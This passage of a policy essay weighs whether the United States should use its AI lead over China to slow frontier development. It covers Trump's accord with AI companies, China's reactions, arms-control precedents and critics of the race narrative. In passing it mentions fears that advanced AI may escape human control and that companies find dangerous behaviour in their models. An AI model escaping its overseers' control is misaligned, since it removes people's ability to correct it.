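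Biden's main safety measure, an executive order of October 2023, required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and safety test results, but it did not limit how fast they could work. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Republican Party had promised six months earlier to repeal Biden's order, so DeepSeek's release of R1 on the day of the revocation can't have been the reason for it.

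The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. It also recommended sensible precautions that did not require anyone to slow down: research into how AI models work and how to control them, and tests of whether the best models threatened national security.

This record up to 2025 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Amodei himself thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, and a government saving its lead for a later danger might have behaved much the same way. The autumn of 2026 is a better test because by then the government knew about the attack on Hugging Face and the heads of several AI companies supported a slowdown.

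Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Basu summarises it as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

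In November Amodei noted that the accord had encouraged the whole industry to let in outside evaluators, who could one day check whether companies were keeping to a slower pace. He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had arranged with China during a state visit in September. Neither step reduced the American lead.

Trump's later statements were mixed. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Taken literally, this would allow a slowdown of several months, because the United States is ahead. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By early December his government had not asked any company to slow down. The new Democratic majority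 in the House may pass a stricter bill, but the Senate would also have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

### How China might respond

A lead lasts longer if the laggard doesn't respond by working harder, but China has strong reasons to work harder. Its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). One Chinese commentator, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei asked for China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its access to chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. That description of the plan is fair, but Amodei would reply that he wants the restrictions in case cooperation fails.

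Anthropic points out that China's main industrial programmes to catch up in chips began years before the American controls of 2022, and argues that these programmes have not come close to replacing American technology. If so, the controls have slowed China more than they have spurred it on, because a country that is behind still needs chips to speed up.

China could also try to slow the United States down. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. To them, a growing American lead might look like a "closing window". Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could destroy much of the advantage behind that lead.

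Supporters of the democratic lead take this danger seriously too. Aschenbrenner expected strong incentives for a first strike during the race to superintelligence. In AI 2027, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan because their country is falling behind. This danger is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because he wanted a lead large enough to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons. The larger the lead China expects the United States to gain, the more reason China has to act first.

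Aschenbrenner answered that China would accept a deal once it knew it had lost. He called this "the path we took with nukes", when the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for their not building bombs. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan while the United States was the only country with the bomb. By the time it negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty alongside the United States, it had thousands of warheads, and the two then offered the bargain to countries without nuclear weapons. That precedent suggests that a joint American and Chinese effort might restrain smaller countries, but it gives little reason to think that China would accept second place.

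Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get one that suits both sides. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. There is some evidence for each view. In 1973 Brezhnev refused to stop testing missiles with several warheads while the United States kept its own, but in 1991 a much weaker Soviet government quickly matched American withdrawals. But Bush had acted first and had not asked Gorbachev to accept a permanent disadvantage.

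### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics think the race with China is mainly a story that helps companies get what they want. The race is supposed to create time for caution, but it has also been used to argue for fewer rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect its right to train on copyrighted material, arguing in both cases that China might otherwise gain an advantage. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, citing the race with America's adversaries as a reason.

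Karpf sees a different race, in which a handful of companies compete for customers and investors' money, and he wrote in September that Anthropic was winning it. The Chinese researcher Xiao Qian, quoted by Stan, points out that Anthropic also competes with Chinese open-source models. Restrictions on China therefore help its business, though its warnings could still be true. Anthropic has also accepted some costs. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it became the only frontier AI company to refuse service to businesses anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in restricted regions such as China.

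Other critics think talk of a race helps to create one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first simply wins, a belief it says is behind much of American policy. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. The missile gap shows how this can happen. But Chinese companies really are building models close to the American ones, and they would probably continue even if Americans stopped calling it a race.

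Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China goes on, but asks what it would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and electricity. A country can therefore slow its most dangerous research without falling behind in everything else that makes it powerful. Bauschard also argues that Amodei's September essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This argument is less convincing because, in the passage he quotes, Amodei fears both that Chinese projects will lose control of their AI and that, if they don't, they will use it to dominate democracies.

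The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the first to build AGI would win nothing, because nobody knows how to control it. A democratic entente that raced to build it would, in his view, be racing towards its own defeat. Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that they want the lead so that they have time to solve the control problem. This answer works only if they stop in time and the lead is long enough.

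It also matters who would control the AI if they succeeded. Current Affairs attacks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a president it considers dangerous. Even the hopeful ending of AI 2027 gives a small committee of company managers and officials power over everyone else, and it turns out well largely because they behave well. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let a dictator stay in power for ever. The leaders of a democracy could misuse it in the same way unless courts, legislatures and voters could still restrain them.

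### An agreement with China first

The AI Futures Project now wants to use the American lead in a different order, starting with an immediate pause. Lifland explains that the pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

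This plan also needs a lead, because the United States would lose time while it negotiated. If it started with the nine-month lead in the earlier example and China kept up its old speed, six months of talks would leave it three months ahead. That is a lot of time to lose on an offer that China might refuse. But if China accepted, the two countries could slow down for years, longer than any plausible American lead would allow.

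Aschenbrenner objected that AI agreements are unstable. When both sides have thousands of nuclear weapons, a few hidden ones make little difference, but a secret AI project might gain a decisive advantage within months. Weak verification makes this serious problem worse. Still, the largest AI projects need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and an agreement would start by monitoring those. Smaller secret projects would become more dangerous if better algorithms let developers do without such large sites.

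China has not welcomed the idea so far. Its foreign ministry called the demand for a slower pace "fearmongering" in September. In Leicht and Singer, Singer thinks this reflected opposition to containment more than a permanent position, and that China may change its mind as its companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. The incident hotline that followed later that month is a small sign that China will cooperate on some risks. In AI 2027, by contrast, Chinese officials want a treaty because they fear losing, but their approaches to American diplomats fail because the Americans would rather increase their lead.

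Amodei wants to pursue talks with China while keeping export controls in place. The controls give the United States something to bargain with and protect it if the talks fail. They also make the talks harder, as China's reaction in September showed. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But a pause shorter than the lead would not let those states build it first, and Lifland would end his proposed pause if China refused to join. He and Amodei differ more over how much of the lead the United States should risk for the chance of an agreement.

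### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Other critics think Amodei asks for too much caution. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins, and calls a slowdown self-sabotage. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight models on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatens both.

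Leavy is right that slowing work on superintelligence would shrink the lead. The leader could also misjudge its margin and fall behind, especially since some Chinese models may be secret. These are good reasons to keep several months in reserve, but not to refuse any slowdown at all. If the United States never slowed down, even a two-year lead would give safety researchers no extra time. Leavy's argument also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could control it.

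Leavy's point about open-weight models is harder to answer. China already leads in them, and people downloaded the Chinese Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants somebody to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, which rules out open weights. If American companies followed such a rule and Chinese ones didn't, developing countries in particular might come to depend on Chinese AI. The United States would then lose sales and influence, but that alone would not shorten its lead in the most capable models, where a slowdown would do the most for safety.
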